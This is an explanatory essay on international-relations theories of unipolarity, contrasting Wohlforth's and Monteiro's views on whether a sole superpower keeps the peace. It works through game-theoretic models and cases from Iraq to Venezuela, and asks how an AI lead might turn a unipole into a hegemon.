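# Unipolar stability theory and whether an AI-enabled sole superpower would keep the peace

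## What it means for one state to be the only great power

Unipolarity is an international system of independent states in which exactly one is a great power. Scholars gave it little thought until the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Since then they have argued about how long such a world can last and, less often, about whether it is peaceful. These questions matter for AI because a country that pulled far enough ahead in the technology might end up in the position the United States held in the 1990s, or in a much stronger one.

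The political scientists William Wohlforth and Nuno Monteiro have given the standard accounts of unipolarity in general. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), Wohlforth argued that when one state is far enough ahead, no other can hope to win a contest for leadership, which removes a major cause of past wars. He thought the leader could also calm quarrels among the other strong states, and that the main danger was that it would lose interest and withdraw. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but he expects that one to keep fighting weak states that defy it and have no protector. If it withdraws instead, he expects the other states to fight among themselves.

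These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the two men are partly counting different wars. Seeing where they do disagree requires knowing how they define their terms.

### Poles and great powers

Polarity is the number of great powers, or "poles", in the international system. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with more than two is multipolar. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives the usual definition of a pole as a state that has an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way and excels in all of them: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces, and competent institutions. These are measured relative to other states. In 2006 the United States had roughly a quarter of world output and 46 percent of world military spending. It spent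 about 4 percent of its GDP on its military, compared with nearly 10 percent at the height of the Cold War. Several other states came close to it in individual resources, but none did in all of them.

Monteiro uses a narrower, military test, which he repeats in a roundtable on his later book (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015). A great power must be able to defend itself, with a fair prospect of not losing even if the strongest state attacked it with everything it had. It must also be able to sustain military operations in at least one region beyond its own, at a level similar to the strongest state's. Christopher Layne, one of the reviewers, would drop the second requirement. On his view, China is already a great power and the world is no longer unipolar. Monteiro replies that definitions are only more or less useful, and that Layne's misses the important fact that Washington did not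 have to worry about what the Chinese armed forces would do when it decided to invade Afghanistan and Iraq.

Whether an AI lead would make the world unipolar depends partly on the definition of unipolarity. Suppose the lead gave one state far better conventional forces everywhere but left its rivals' nuclear missiles in working order. Monteiro would call that world unipolar, but Layne would not.

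### How the Cold War ended, and when

From the late 1940s the system had two poles, the United States and the Soviet Union, and their rivalry drew in much of the world through alliances. In the autumn of 1989 Moscow let its client states in Eastern Europe go their own way, and the Berlin Wall opened that November. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991. Writers disagree about when in this sequence unipolarity began. Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), puts the end of the Cold War in 1989, and his tables count unipolar years from 1990. Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), dates unipolarity from the Soviet demise. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), recall that the columnist Charles Krauthammer announced a "unipolar moment" in 1990/91, before the Soviet collapse. The American-led war that drove Iraq out of Kuwait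 in early 1991 is the first war of the unipolar era on Monteiro's dating, but it falls before the era if unipolarity began with the Soviet dissolution.

### Unipolarity, hegemony and empire

Monteiro defines a unipolar system by three features. It contains many formally equal states, unlike an empire such as Rome. Those states have no ruler above them, and only one of them is a great power.

Theorists use the word "anarchy" to mean the absence of a ruler, not disorder. No authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their promises, so, as Waltz puts it, a state cannot be sure today's friend will stay one. Anarchy persists under unipolarity because the sole great power, the unipole, cannot control events everywhere, and other states can often get their way on matters they care about more than it does.

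Suppose the lead grew until the strongest state could control the external behaviour of all the others. Monteiro calls that hegemony. Every country might keep its flag and its government, but the system would now be a hierarchy. (Other writers use the word more loosely; Waltz applies it to American leadership in Europe.)

Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth define unipolarity by material resources alone and leave open how much influence those resources give a state. The 2011 book version of their essay, *Unipolarity, state behavior, and systemic consequences*, adds that even a unipole may not get the outcomes it prefers. For example, when Monteiro wrote in 2011, the United States had opposed the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran for years without persuading either country to stop.

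A unipole can defend the existing order, revise it in its own favour, or leave a region alone, and the distribution of power does not determine which it chooses. Much of Monteiro's disagreement with Wohlforth comes from this freedom, since the peace Wohlforth predicts depends on a leader that stays engaged and does not try to take more.

### Major powers, minor powers and their options

Monteiro divides the other states into major and minor powers. A major power cannot project force as the unipole does, but it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if the unipole launches an all-out attack against it. A minor power has no such chance and so cannot deter the unipole. In practice he counts states with nuclear weapons as major powers, which in 2011 gave him eight: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

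Under this criterion, Japan, then the world's third-largest economy, is a minor power like Nauru, while North Korea is a major power like China. Jeffrey Taliaferro objected to this in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, and Monteiro conceded that the line is arbitrary and that other questions might need a finer scheme. He also pointed out that the criterion is the ability to defend oneself, and that nuclear weapons are only its present-day marker. If some technology made them obsolete, a state could drop from major to minor power while keeping its whole arsenal, which is one reason AI matters so much to the theory.

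A state that faces a much stronger one can try to balance against it by building counter-power. Waltz describes two ways to do this. The state can increase its own strength (internal balancing) or ally with others (external balancing). External balancing is hard under unipolarity because there is no other great power to ally with.

The alternative is accommodation, which means accepting the unipole's preferences in foreign policy. Monteiro prefers this word to the more common "bandwagoning" because a state can go along without courting the unipole or joining its side. He expects most states to accommodate. He calls a minor power that refuses a "recalcitrant minor power" and predicts wars mostly with these states.

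Soft balancing lies between the two. *Soft Balancing against the United States* (Pape 2005) defines it as using international institutions, economic measures and diplomacy to delay and frustrate the stronger state's policies without challenging its military superiority. *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (Paul 2005) finds examples in the responses to the American interventions in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. Second-tier powers formed temporary coalitions and bargained inside the United Nations, but both wars went ahead. Soft balancing can make a unipole's policies harder to carry out, but it does not change the distribution of military power.

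### Which wars count

Three ranks of state allow six pairings of belligerents. Monteiro asks what Wohlforth's argument implies for each.

| Belligerents | Wohlforth's argument, as Monteiro reads it | Monteiro's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Two great powers | Impossible | Agrees |
| Great power and major power | No major power can hope to prevail, so none tries | Agrees |
| Great power and minor power | Opposition costs too much, so weak states side with the leader | Likely while the unipole pursues dominance |
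| Two major powers | The leader prevents it | Unlikely while the leader defends the status quo; possible if it withdraws |
| Major power and minor power | The argument applies with less force | Possible, especially if the unipole withdraws |
| Two minor powers | Largely outside the argument | Possible, especially if the unipole withdraws |

The first row is true by definition, so it is not evidence of how peaceful unipolarity is. If a second great power appeared and fought the first, the system would already have stopped being unipolar, so Monteiro treats such wars as part of the question of how long unipolarity lasts. The second row is a real prediction, and both men make it.

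Their sharpest disagreement is over the third row. In a review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) conceded that earlier theory, including his own, had covered only conflict among major powers, but he did not concede that unipolarity is warlike. He had claimed in 1999 that unipolarity lacked two big problems, rivalry for leadership and balancing against the leader, and he thought the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did not refute this. Both positions can be true. People who mainly fear a war between nuclear-armed major powers have good reason to find unipolarity reassuring, though people in Baghdad or Belgrade have much less.

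### Two meanings of "stability"

The word "stability" has also caused confusion. Monteiro recounts that in 1964 Waltz took a system's stability to include both its durability and how peacefully adjustment happened within it. By 1979 Waltz had narrowed the definition to durability, and in 1993 he called combining the two a mistake. Wohlforth returned to the 1964 definition in his article, using "stable" to mean both lasting and peaceful, while Monteiro avoids the word.

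A unipolar system can be durable without being peaceful. Waltz considered unipolarity the least durable arrangement because dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because other states worry about unbalanced power even when the dominant state behaves with restraint. Wohlforth expected unipolarity to be both durable and peaceful. Monteiro thinks it can last in a nuclear world if the unipole makes room for the economic growth of rising powers, but he still expects frequent wars. An AI lead that nobody could overturn would therefore make unipolarity durable without guaranteeing peace.

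### When a lead is too large for the theory

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Building it first would not automatically make a state a unipole, since rivals might build or copy it soon afterwards. A decisive strategic advantage is a stronger condition, in which one actor's lead over all others is large enough for it to impose its will on them and keep that position. AGI could exist for years without anyone gaining such an advantage.

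A state with a decisive strategic advantage would be a hegemon in Monteiro's sense. The United States fell short of this after the Cold War because it had limited forces and attention to deploy worldwide, and because eight other states had nuclear weapons. AI could in principle weaken both limits by running surveillance, planning and unmanned forces in many places at once, and by helping to find and destroy the missiles and submarines that deterrence depends on. If it weakened both enough, every other state would be a minor power, and the leader could dictate all their foreign policies.

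At that point, Monteiro says, his theory would no longer apply. It is about independent states under anarchy, so it can't be used to predict whether there would be peace under a hegemon. Resistance might be hopeless and therefore rare, or the hegemon might spend its time putting down revolts.

Another limit of Monteiro's argument matters at least as much for AI. He holds the distribution of power between the unipole and the major powers fixed, and explicitly leaves aside how a unipole might grow into a hegemon. His argument therefore best fits a lead that is large, partial and fairly steady, with rivals who are outclassed in conventional forces but can still retaliate. A state whose AI lead was widening every year would be in the transition he leaves aside, and its rivals would have to decide what to do while they could still deter it.

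## Why an unchallengeable lead should end great-power war

Some of the worst conflicts between great powers were contests over which of them would lead. Brooks and Wohlforth trace the First World War to Germany's challenge to British leadership, and the Cold War to the Soviet challenge to American leadership. In 1999 Wohlforth argued that nobody would start such a contest without some hope of winning it, so a large enough lead should prevent it. His argument has five steps:

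1. One state leads in every important element of power at once.
2. No other state can therefore expect to beat it, in a war or in a long rivalry.
3. Hegemonic rivalry, the contest for leadership of the system, disappears.
4. The leader can decide any quarrel it joins, so it can calm disputes among the next tier of states.
5. Those states then have less reason to compete with one another, and opposing the leader costs them more than siding with it.

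*从霸权稳定论到单极稳定论* ("From Hegemonic Stability to Unipolar Stability"; Wang Yiwei and Tang Xiaosong, 2000) explains that the argument combines two older theories. Hegemonic theory holds that a clear leader prevents fights over who leads. Waltz's version of balance-of-power theory holds that a system with fewer great powers is safer. Waltz thought two was the smallest possible number, but Wohlforth extended the reasoning to one.

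### A lead in everything at once

Wohlforth thought that no state would be able to take on the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for many decades. A later chapter gives the measures in detail. There Wohlforth, in *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (2002), compared the United States with Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Japan:

| Measure, about 2000 | American share of the seven-power total |
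|---|---|
| Economic output | 43% |
| High-technology production | 40% |
| All research and development | 50% |
| Military spending | 55% |
| Military research and development | 80% |

The United States spent 3 to 4 percent of its economic output on its armed forces, so it could have spent much more if a rival had appeared.

Earlier leaders had large advantages too, but only in some kinds of power. Britain in the nineteenth century had the most trade and the best navy. According to Monteiro, its planners wanted the Royal Navy to be as strong as the next two navies combined. But France and Russia each spent more on their armed forces than Britain and had more men under arms, according to Brooks and Wohlforth. In the early 1870s Britain produced 24 percent of the six leading powers' output, and the United States already produced as much.

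The United States had an even larger economic lead just after 1945 than in 2000, because the war had ruined every other big economy. It also had the strongest air and naval forces. But the Soviet Union kept up with it militarily overall and was better placed to seize territory in Europe and Asia. A rival of Britain in 1870 or of the United States in 1950 could hope to do well by competing where the leader was weak, but Wohlforth saw no such opening for rivals of the United States after 1991.

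He also used an index of how concentrated power was among the top six states. The index is the standard deviation of their percentage shares divided by the maximum possible standard deviation. It runs from 0, when all six are equal, to 1, when one state has all the power. By this measure, power was more concentrated around 1950 than at the end of the century, which seems to count against the theory that concentrated power ends rivalry.

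This is because the index can be about as high with two dominant states as with one. If two states each account for 45 percent of military spending and four others share the rest equally, the index is 0.54. For the six biggest spenders in Wohlforth's figures for 2000, it is 0.51. The United States had about 60 percent of their total that year, and no other state had as much as 10 percent. On his argument, the world of 2000 was safer than the one with two dominant states, despite its lower index, because the gap between the strongest state and the next one discourages a challenge.

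### When a lead deters and when it provokes

A lead must be very wide to rule out a challenge. Suppose a state thinks a challenge has a probability *p* of succeeding, values success at *V*, and expects losses of *C* whether or not it succeeds. The challenge is worth making only if *pV* is greater than *C*. A narrow lead leaves *p* not far below one half, so an ambitious state may well decide to try. A very wide lead pushes *p* towards zero and also raises *C*, since the challenger attracts what Wohlforth called the "focused enmity" of a much stronger state. Even a government that hates the existing order then has no reason to challenge it.

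In his 2002 chapter, Wohlforth described this as a threshold. Once the strongest state holds a large enough share of power, building a counterweight is too great a burden for the others, and any further growth in its lead makes the system more stable. Below the threshold, a growing lead can still provoke resistance. According to Wang and Tang, he thought in 1999 that the necessary share was lower than the 50 percent many analysts assumed.

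According to Wohlforth, Napoleon's France crossed the threshold for a few years, though from a much narrower base than the United States later had. In 1811 Russia was the only continental empire still free to oppose France, but it was collaborating with France against Britain. Then the fighting in Spain and Russia showed that France was weaker than people had believed, and the other powers turned against it one after another. So the lead has to be visible as well as large. Ikenberry and colleagues similarly write that theories of polarity predict more reliably when a real system passes the threshold more clearly.

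A weakness of Wohlforth's theory is that part of it is true by definition, because he defines a unipolar system as one past the threshold. If a state built a counterweight, he could reply that the system had not been unipolar, or had stopped being so. One can test his claim that the United States was past the threshold in the 1990s and would stay there for decades, but nobody can calculate the threshold beforehand.

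The same reasoning suggests that the danger comes when a wide lead shrinks. A state that once had no hope of winning may start to think it can, and the leader may notice. Power transition theory deals with these conflicts between rising and declining states. Wohlforth's argument is consistent with it, since he expects peace only while the gap lasts.

### Why it helps to be across an ocean

Geography also supports the argument. Armies are hard to move over long distances, so governments usually worry more about their neighbours than about the global distribution of power. The United States has an ocean on either side and weak, friendly states to the north and south. Its possible challengers are close to one another in and around Eurasia.

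If China had started to arm itself to the American level, it would have frightened its neighbours well before it could constrain the United States, and they could have armed in response or turned to Washington for help. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that, unlike the United States, the Habsburgs, Napoleon and the Soviet Union sat in the middle of the states they threatened. They also specialised in taking territory, the kind of power that frightens neighbours most.

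An offshore leader therefore needs a smaller lead than a continental one, because the other powers have more pressing worries close to home. Wohlforth treated this as a bonus, since he thought the American lead was large enough to survive even if the United States had been in Eurasia. Still, the argument is partly specific to the United States. With the same share of world power, China would alarm Russia, Japan and India more than the United States does, and it would need a bigger lead to be as safe from challenge.

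### Rank

States might also fight over status. In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), Wohlforth disputed the prevailing view that unipolarity has no clear effect on great-power conflict and that its end would not bring back the danger of great-power war. He thought this view wrongly assumed that people mainly want tangible things such as safety and wealth, and that the distribution of power has little to do with how content the major powers are. He argued that people care a great deal about their relative standing for its own sake.

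Under unipolarity, the lopsided distribution of power leaves less doubt about rank. When two states are close, each may be able to claim first place because it leads in something, and resent the other's claim. Wohlforth had already described how this happens in his 2002 chapter. If the leader is strong mainly in one kind of power, others try to make a different kind count for more. Britain's rivals, for example, could say that armies mattered more than fleets. A leader that is ahead in everything leaves them no other plausible measure of rank, and Wohlforth expected them to accept its position more easily.

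If Wohlforth is right, the return of a second great power would be dangerous even if the two had few substantive disputes. But the evidence is thin. He admits that states pursue status together with other aims, in complicated ways, and Monteiro concludes that a decisive test may be impossible. A settled ranking can also breed resentment. Brooks and Wohlforth grant that other countries find so much American power unfair and at times frightening. The status argument can still hold if that resentment does not lead to a serious bid for first place.

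Major powers have competed militarily very little under unipolarity, but many scholars doubt that unipolarity is the reason, as Wohlforth notes in the 2011 book version, *Unipolarity, status competition, and great power war*. Nuclear weapons, democracy and trade are other possible explanations. In 2002 he deliberately set such factors aside and reasoned as if only the distribution of material power had changed since the eighteenth century. This was a fair way to find out whether power alone could explain the calm, but it can't tell us how much power actually contributed.

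### Whether the leader stays involved

The fourth and fifth steps of the argument require the leader to act. In Wohlforth's account, it has the means and the motive to maintain alliances and other security institutions, which ease local conflicts and save the other major powers from expensive competition. After the Cold War, the United States kept NATO, extended it into Central Europe, and strengthened its alliance with Japan. A government would gain little by arming against a neighbour that the United States protected, because the side Washington backed would almost certainly win.

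Military budgets in the 1990s mostly fit this argument. Between 1995 and 1999, spending fell from 3 to 2.5 percent of GDP in Britain, from 3.1 to 2.7 percent in France, and from 1.7 to 1.5 percent in Germany. China's rose from 1.8 to 2.1 percent. These figures are weak evidence that American management was responsible, because Europeans would probably have spent less after the Soviet collapse anyway.

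Monteiro disputes this part of the argument. He argues that nothing about unipolarity obliges the leader to keep defending the status quo, and he doubts that peace among the major powers would be secure if the leader stopped.

Charles Kupchan, in *Hollow Hegemony or Stable Multipolarity?* (2002), agrees with Wohlforth that no single country was likely to catch up with the United States for decades. But he thinks the polarity of a system depends on what states are willing to do with their power as well as on how much they have. After Napoleon's defeat, Britain and Russia were much stronger than Austria, Prussia and France. The five nevertheless managed Europe as rough equals, partly because Britain wanted to limit its commitments on the continent. Kupchan thinks the United States could likewise end unipolarity by losing interest, even if it kept its lead.

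Kupchan also argues that oceans make the United States less threatening to others but also safer, so it has less need to police distant regions. He saw signs of this in the 1999 war over Kosovo, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia. President Clinton refused to send ground troops. About a month into the bombing, before the United States had suffered any casualties, the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a resolution to endorse the air campaign. At the end of the decade, only 2 or 3 percent of Americans considered foreign policy a primary concern.

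Kupchan expected the retreat to come soon, but it didn't for at least a decade. Monteiro, writing in 2011, found that the United States had, overall, kept to a strategy of dominance since the Cold War. He thought this made his own theory hard to test, because there had been few chances to see what happens when the leader leaves. The United States did largely disengage from Africa after it pulled out of Somalia in 1994, but none of the major powers on his list is African, so that case offers little evidence of how major powers behave without supervision.

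Wohlforth had already recognised much of this. In 1999 he warned against American withdrawal and suggested that the short-sightedness of American domestic institutions might be the greatest threat to the system. In 2002 he wrote that the distribution of power was consistent with American engagement but did not require it. He also noted that unipolarity might make engagement harder to sustain, because Americans would face fewer threats and so have less reason to pay for it.

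In his review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) accepted that his own argument had been incomplete. He wrote that there were good reasons to expect neither a contest for leadership nor a coalition against the leader under unipolarity, but that these reasons did not fully explain why the major powers had so little conflict with one another. A full explanation also had to include the leader's choice to provide security in the most important regions.

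Wohlforth had presented peace as a result of the distribution of power. After the concession, the distribution explains only why no state competes for leadership, and peace among the other major powers depends on a policy that voters or a president can reverse.

The leader's willingness to act may matter even for its own relations with the major powers. A state with no hope of replacing the leader can still be tempted to fight it over something close to home. Ikenberry and colleagues acknowledge that other powers can contest American forces in or near their own territory, especially where nuclear deterrence is credible. Fear of the leader's enmity should discourage such a fight, but only if the other state believes the leader cares enough about the dispute to act. Wohlforth said in 1999 that the leader's advantages matter only to the degree that it is engaged, which seems to apply here too.

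Wang and Tang object to the theory on political grounds, arguing that if unipolarity is good for stability, anything done to preserve it, including war, will look legitimate. Wohlforth's premises do not directly justify such wars, since a leader that nobody can challenge should rarely need one to keep its place. But he did advise Washington that doing too little was more dangerous than doing too much, and a government looking for reasons to intervene could cite that advice.

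### The wars it never ruled out

Wohlforth expected less conflict among the strongest states under unipolarity than under two or more great powers, but he wrote in 1999 that unipolarity "does not imply the end of all conflict". In 2012 he maintained that the record supported this view.

The theory does not require the leader to get its way everywhere. Wohlforth thought it unreasonable to conclude, as some writers did, that the world was not really unipolar because the United States had failed to settle regional conflicts and civil wars. The European great powers often failed to get their way in the Balkans in the nineteenth century and remained great powers, and the United States remained a superpower after it lost in Vietnam. A state can be strong enough to deter every possible rival and still be unable to impose a government on a distant country without greater losses and expense than it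 is willing to accept.

He was more tentative about weaker states, and conceded in 2012 that his theory had largely left them out. In 1999 he wrote that his argument applied with less force to competition between regional powers, or between a second-tier state and a lesser one that had no close ties to the leader. He had long thought that unipolarity made the American interventions against weak states after 1991 possible but did not require them.

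## Why a sole superpower fights weak states that defy it

Monteiro built his theory around the weak states that Wohlforth's largely left out. He asks what happens when a government has a dispute with the strongest state and no other great power to turn to.

During the Cold War, a weak state that defied one superpower could often find a sponsor in the other. If the United States threatened a friend of the Soviet Union, it had to consider how the Soviets would respond. A small dispute could grow into a confrontation between the superpowers, and that danger made both more careful. When Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt in 1956, the Soviet Union threatened to retaliate. Monteiro recalls in the roundtable by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015) that the United States urged its allies to pull back, aware that the Soviets might act. When there is only one great power, no other state can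 make a comparable threat on a weak state's behalf.

### From distrust to war

A unipole may be content with the status quo, but weak states can't be sure of that, and little prevents the unipole from changing its mind later. With no other great power to ally with, a weak state that fears the unipole must either accommodate it or resist alone.

Monteiro thinks most states accommodate the unipole. Major powers risk little by doing so, since they could still deter the unipole if it turned on them, and they can gain a lot from the existing order. Minor powers cannot deter it, but most still think resisting would be worse than accommodating.

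Some minor powers decide otherwise because of their neighbours. A unipole that wants to dominate a region needs partners there, and those partners usually have old quarrels with nearby states. When the unipole protects one side, the other finds it harder to protect itself and has less to lose by upsetting the regional order. Monteiro compares such states to Japan in 1941 and to Egypt and Syria in 1973, which knew they were weaker than the countries they attacked but found their situation unacceptable. In the last section's inequality, a challenge was worth making only if *pV* exceeded *C*. A state that places little value on what it has has a smaller *C*, so it may resist even when *p* is low.

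Under anarchy every state must look after itself, which theorists call "self-help". Monteiro says a recalcitrant minor power faces "extreme self-help". Such a state is unsure of the unipole's intentions, too weak to deter it, and unable to find a great-power ally. A friendly major power would help much less than a great power, since it can't send much force abroad and usually prefers to stay on good terms with the unipole. Of these conditions, only the lack of any possible great-power ally is unique to unipolarity, so Monteiro's claim that unipolarity causes these wars depends heavily on how much great-power allies help.

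He describes two paths to war from this position. In the first, the weak state arms itself by strengthening its conventional defences, preparing for guerrilla war, or trying to build nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Even a unipole content with the status quo has reasons to object, because it could hardly coerce or overthrow a government with such nuclear weapons, and neighbouring states might arm in response. The unipole therefore demands that the weak state stop. The weak state may refuse because it would probably lose a war but would certainly remain vulnerable if it gave in. The unipole may then attack before the weapons are ready.

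On the other path, the weak state tests what the unipole will tolerate. It might take a piece of territory or change its international alignment. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "salami tactics", because the state takes one slice at a time and hopes that no single slice is worth a war. The unipole may decide that one of these moves goes too far and demand that the weak state reverse it. The weak state may refuse because it doubts that the unipole will fight, or because it fears that yielding once will invite more demands. Todd Sechser, another political scientist, has argued that this fear makes it harder for a very strong state to get its way by threats.

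Either kind of war encourages other recalcitrant states to arm. If the war also ties down the unipole's forces, those states are more likely to finish arming before the unipole can stop them.

### When it pays to attack early

War is destructive, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that states may still fail to settle when power is about to shift sharply, because the side growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand more. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Monteiro extended the argument to cases in which a state causes the shift itself by arming.

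Suppose, for example, that the unipole and a weak state both want a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner keeps the prize for both periods. The unipole has a 0.9 probability of winning then, but only 0.5 after the weak state has armed. Each side loses 0.1 in any war, even if it wins.

- If the unipole fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7.
- If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize, or 1, in the first period. In the second, the weak state could expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war and will not settle for less. That leaves at most 0.6 for the unipole, for a total of 1.6.

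The unipole therefore attacks, even if the weak state offers it everything in the first period. The weak state can expect only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from this war. Both would do better if the unipole took the whole prize now and three quarters of it later. That would give the unipole 1.75 and the weak state 0.25. But once the weak state had armed, it could get 0.4 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep the bargain.

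If arming would reduce the unipole's chance of winning only to 0.8, the weak state could expect just 0.1 from a later war. The unipole could then get up to 0.9 in the second period and 1.9 in total, so it would not attack. More generally, let *p* be the unipole's chance of winning now, *q* its chance later, and *c* the damage war does to each side. The unipole does better by attacking when 2*p* − *c* is greater than 1 + *q* + *c*. With *p* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.1, it attacks if *q* would fall below 0.6.

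So small improvements in a weak state's army should not provoke a preventive war, but a nuclear arsenal might, because it could greatly change the balance of power.

The example assumes that the weak state will arm. But Debs and Monteiro find that a government that expects to be attacked for arming will refrain if the unipole can see what it is doing. If it can arm secretly, it may hope to finish the weapons before revealing them. The unipole knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence, sometimes hitting a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

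### Three strategies and their wars

The unipole's aims affect which wars occur. Monteiro divides the international status quo into borders, political alignments and the distribution of power. Under defensive dominance, the unipole tries to keep all three as they are. Under offensive dominance, it tries to change at least one of them in its favour. Under disengagement, it lets other states change them.

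| Strategy | Main wars Monteiro expects | How they start |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | The unipole against recalcitrant minor powers | A weak state arms or makes small revisions, and the unipole tries to stop or reverse them |
| Offensive dominance | The unipole against recalcitrant minor powers | The unipole makes demands that threaten a government's survival, or attacks to stop it arming |
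| Disengagement | Major and minor powers against one another | Regional rivals compete without the unipole to restrain them |

He expects a new unipole to begin with some form of dominance, because it inherits alliances from the previous era and may be tempted to remake the world while nobody can stop it. Later, the expense of repeated wars may turn its public against the strategy. A unipole can also follow different strategies in different regions. On his account, the United States mostly defended the status quo in the 1990s. From late 2001 to 2005, it pursued offensive dominance in the Middle East while remaining defensive in Europe and East Asia.

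If the superpower disengaged, each region would become a small international system of its own. In a region led by two states, each would concentrate on the other, and neither could find a strong local ally if it fell behind. In a region led by three or more, several might gang up on one, they might misjudge one another's strength, or each might leave the others to resist an aggressor.

The unipole would avoid war only by withdrawing completely from every region beyond its own, ending its alliances and bringing its troops home. If it withdrew only partly, weak states would still fear its return and arm against it. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Taliaferro could not imagine an American president withdrawing completely unless there were an economic catastrophe. Monteiro agreed, but he wanted a theory that applied to any unipole, not just the United States. He also thought withdrawal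 would set off arms races that would shrink the unipole's lead.

In his book, Monteiro expects defensive dominance to lead to wars, but he still recommends it for the United States because he thinks the other two strategies would erode the American lead. So he does not see those wars as a sign that the strategy has failed.

### Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. According to Monteiro, Saddam Hussein was convinced that the United States would not oppose him. His belief had some basis, since the American government was undecided at first, and British prime minister Margaret Thatcher reportedly persuaded President Bush to act. The United Nations authorised force if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991. The American-led coalition attacked two days after the deadline and drove the Iraqis out in six weeks. Monteiro notes that Iraq had the world's fifth-largest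 army, with over 3,000 Soviet-designed tanks, but killed only 148 Americans in combat.

The best evidence for his theory comes from Tariq Aziz, Saddam's foreign minister. "We don't have a patron anymore," he complained after the war, adding that the war would never have happened if Iraq still had Soviet support. Aziz had an obvious interest in blaming Moscow for the defeat, but the Soviet Union was pulling back from foreign commitments.

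The Gulf War fits the path of testing limits less neatly, because Iraq seized all of Kuwait at once rather than making a series of small gains. The United States had also fought to reverse the invasion of South Korea in 1950, even though North Korea had Soviet backing. Unipolarity probably made the Gulf War easier and less risky for the United States to fight, but an invasion on this scale might have led it to intervene in a bipolar world too.

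Serbian leaders misjudged how much violence the United States would accept in Kosovo, a Yugoslav province with a secessionist movement. In early 1999 outside governments proposed an agreement that would restore Kosovo's autonomy and station NATO troops there. When Serbian leaders refused, NATO bombed Yugoslavia until they accepted a compromise in June.

Serbia had counted on its traditional friend Russia, a major power with thousands of nuclear weapons, to press NATO to stop. But on 6 May Russia agreed on a peace plan with the Group of Seven, made up of rich Western democracies and Japan, and by mid-May it was urging Serbia to accept the plan. This fits Monteiro's prediction that major powers will make disappointing sponsors.

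The rest of the mechanism fits Kosovo poorly. Serbia was not arming to deter the United States, and it was fighting inside its own borders, so it had not revised any of the three elements in Monteiro's definition of the status quo. His article treats the war as a product of defensive dominance, but his book treats it as a case of offensive dominance, as Taliaferro notes in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues. Offensive dominance seems the better label, since NATO was demanding change. But if one war can illustrate either strategy, the strategies do not support very precise predictions.

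### Afghanistan in 2001

The United States attacked Afghanistan after al-Qaeda, which was based there, carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wohlforth found it hard to connect Monteiro's logic to what the Taliban, al-Qaeda or the Bush White House did in those years. The Taliban, the Islamist movement then ruling most of the country, were not close to acquiring a deterrent that the United States had to forestall, and they had not seized a neighbour's territory to see whether Washington would object. A great power in any system would have had a strong motive to respond to an attack that killed thousands of its citizens.

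Monteiro describes the removal of the Taliban as part of a shift to offensive dominance. That fairly describes American aims but does not explain why they changed. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Taliaferro likewise complained that the theory has no mechanism for moving a unipole from one strategy to another. He also asked whether terrorist groups with a haven in a failed state count as minor powers. Monteiro answered that they do if they capture the state or territory within it, but that groups merely operating inside a state fall outside his theory. Al-Qaeda had not captured Afghanistan, and although the Taliban had, their own behaviour towards other states was not the main reason for the war.

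The lack of a sponsor still mattered, because it meant the United States could invade a landlocked country in Central Asia without fearing war with another great power. This helps explain how the United States could respond as it did, but it responded because of the attacks.

Much of the later fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq is even further from Monteiro's theory, which concerns war between states. Soon after the initial invasions, both countries had internationally recognised governments that accepted American help against rebels, so the fighting had become civil war with foreign participation. Wohlforth estimated that these two counterinsurgency campaigns accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990.

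Whatever made the invasions possible arguably helped cause the long campaigns that followed, since without the invasions there would have been no insurgencies to fight. But the invasions did not make the campaigns last as long as they did. Decisions about occupation, local politics and when to leave also mattered, and a theory about the number of great powers does not explain them.

### Venezuela in 2026

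In a footnote to his 2011 article, Monteiro named Cuba and Venezuela as examples of the few recalcitrant minor powers left in the Western Hemisphere. He argued that neither had a nuclear programme because the United States would have struck first. Venezuela still had no nuclear deterrent when American forces seized its president.

On 3 January 2026, American forces carried out strikes across Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, with few American casualties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026). The United States took the couple to New York to face charges that included drug trafficking and "narco-terrorism". In the months before, it had attacked boats it accused of carrying drugs, seized ships carrying Venezuelan oil, and destroyed a port facility with a drone.

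The United States was far stronger than Venezuela. It used more than 150 military aircraft in the Maduro operation, including stealth fighters and bombers (Kinnard and Price, 2026, *More than 150 U.S. military aircraft were used in the operation*). Venezuela buried dozens of soldiers killed in the operation (Garcia Cano, 2026, *Venezuela's military buries soldiers killed in Maduro operation*).

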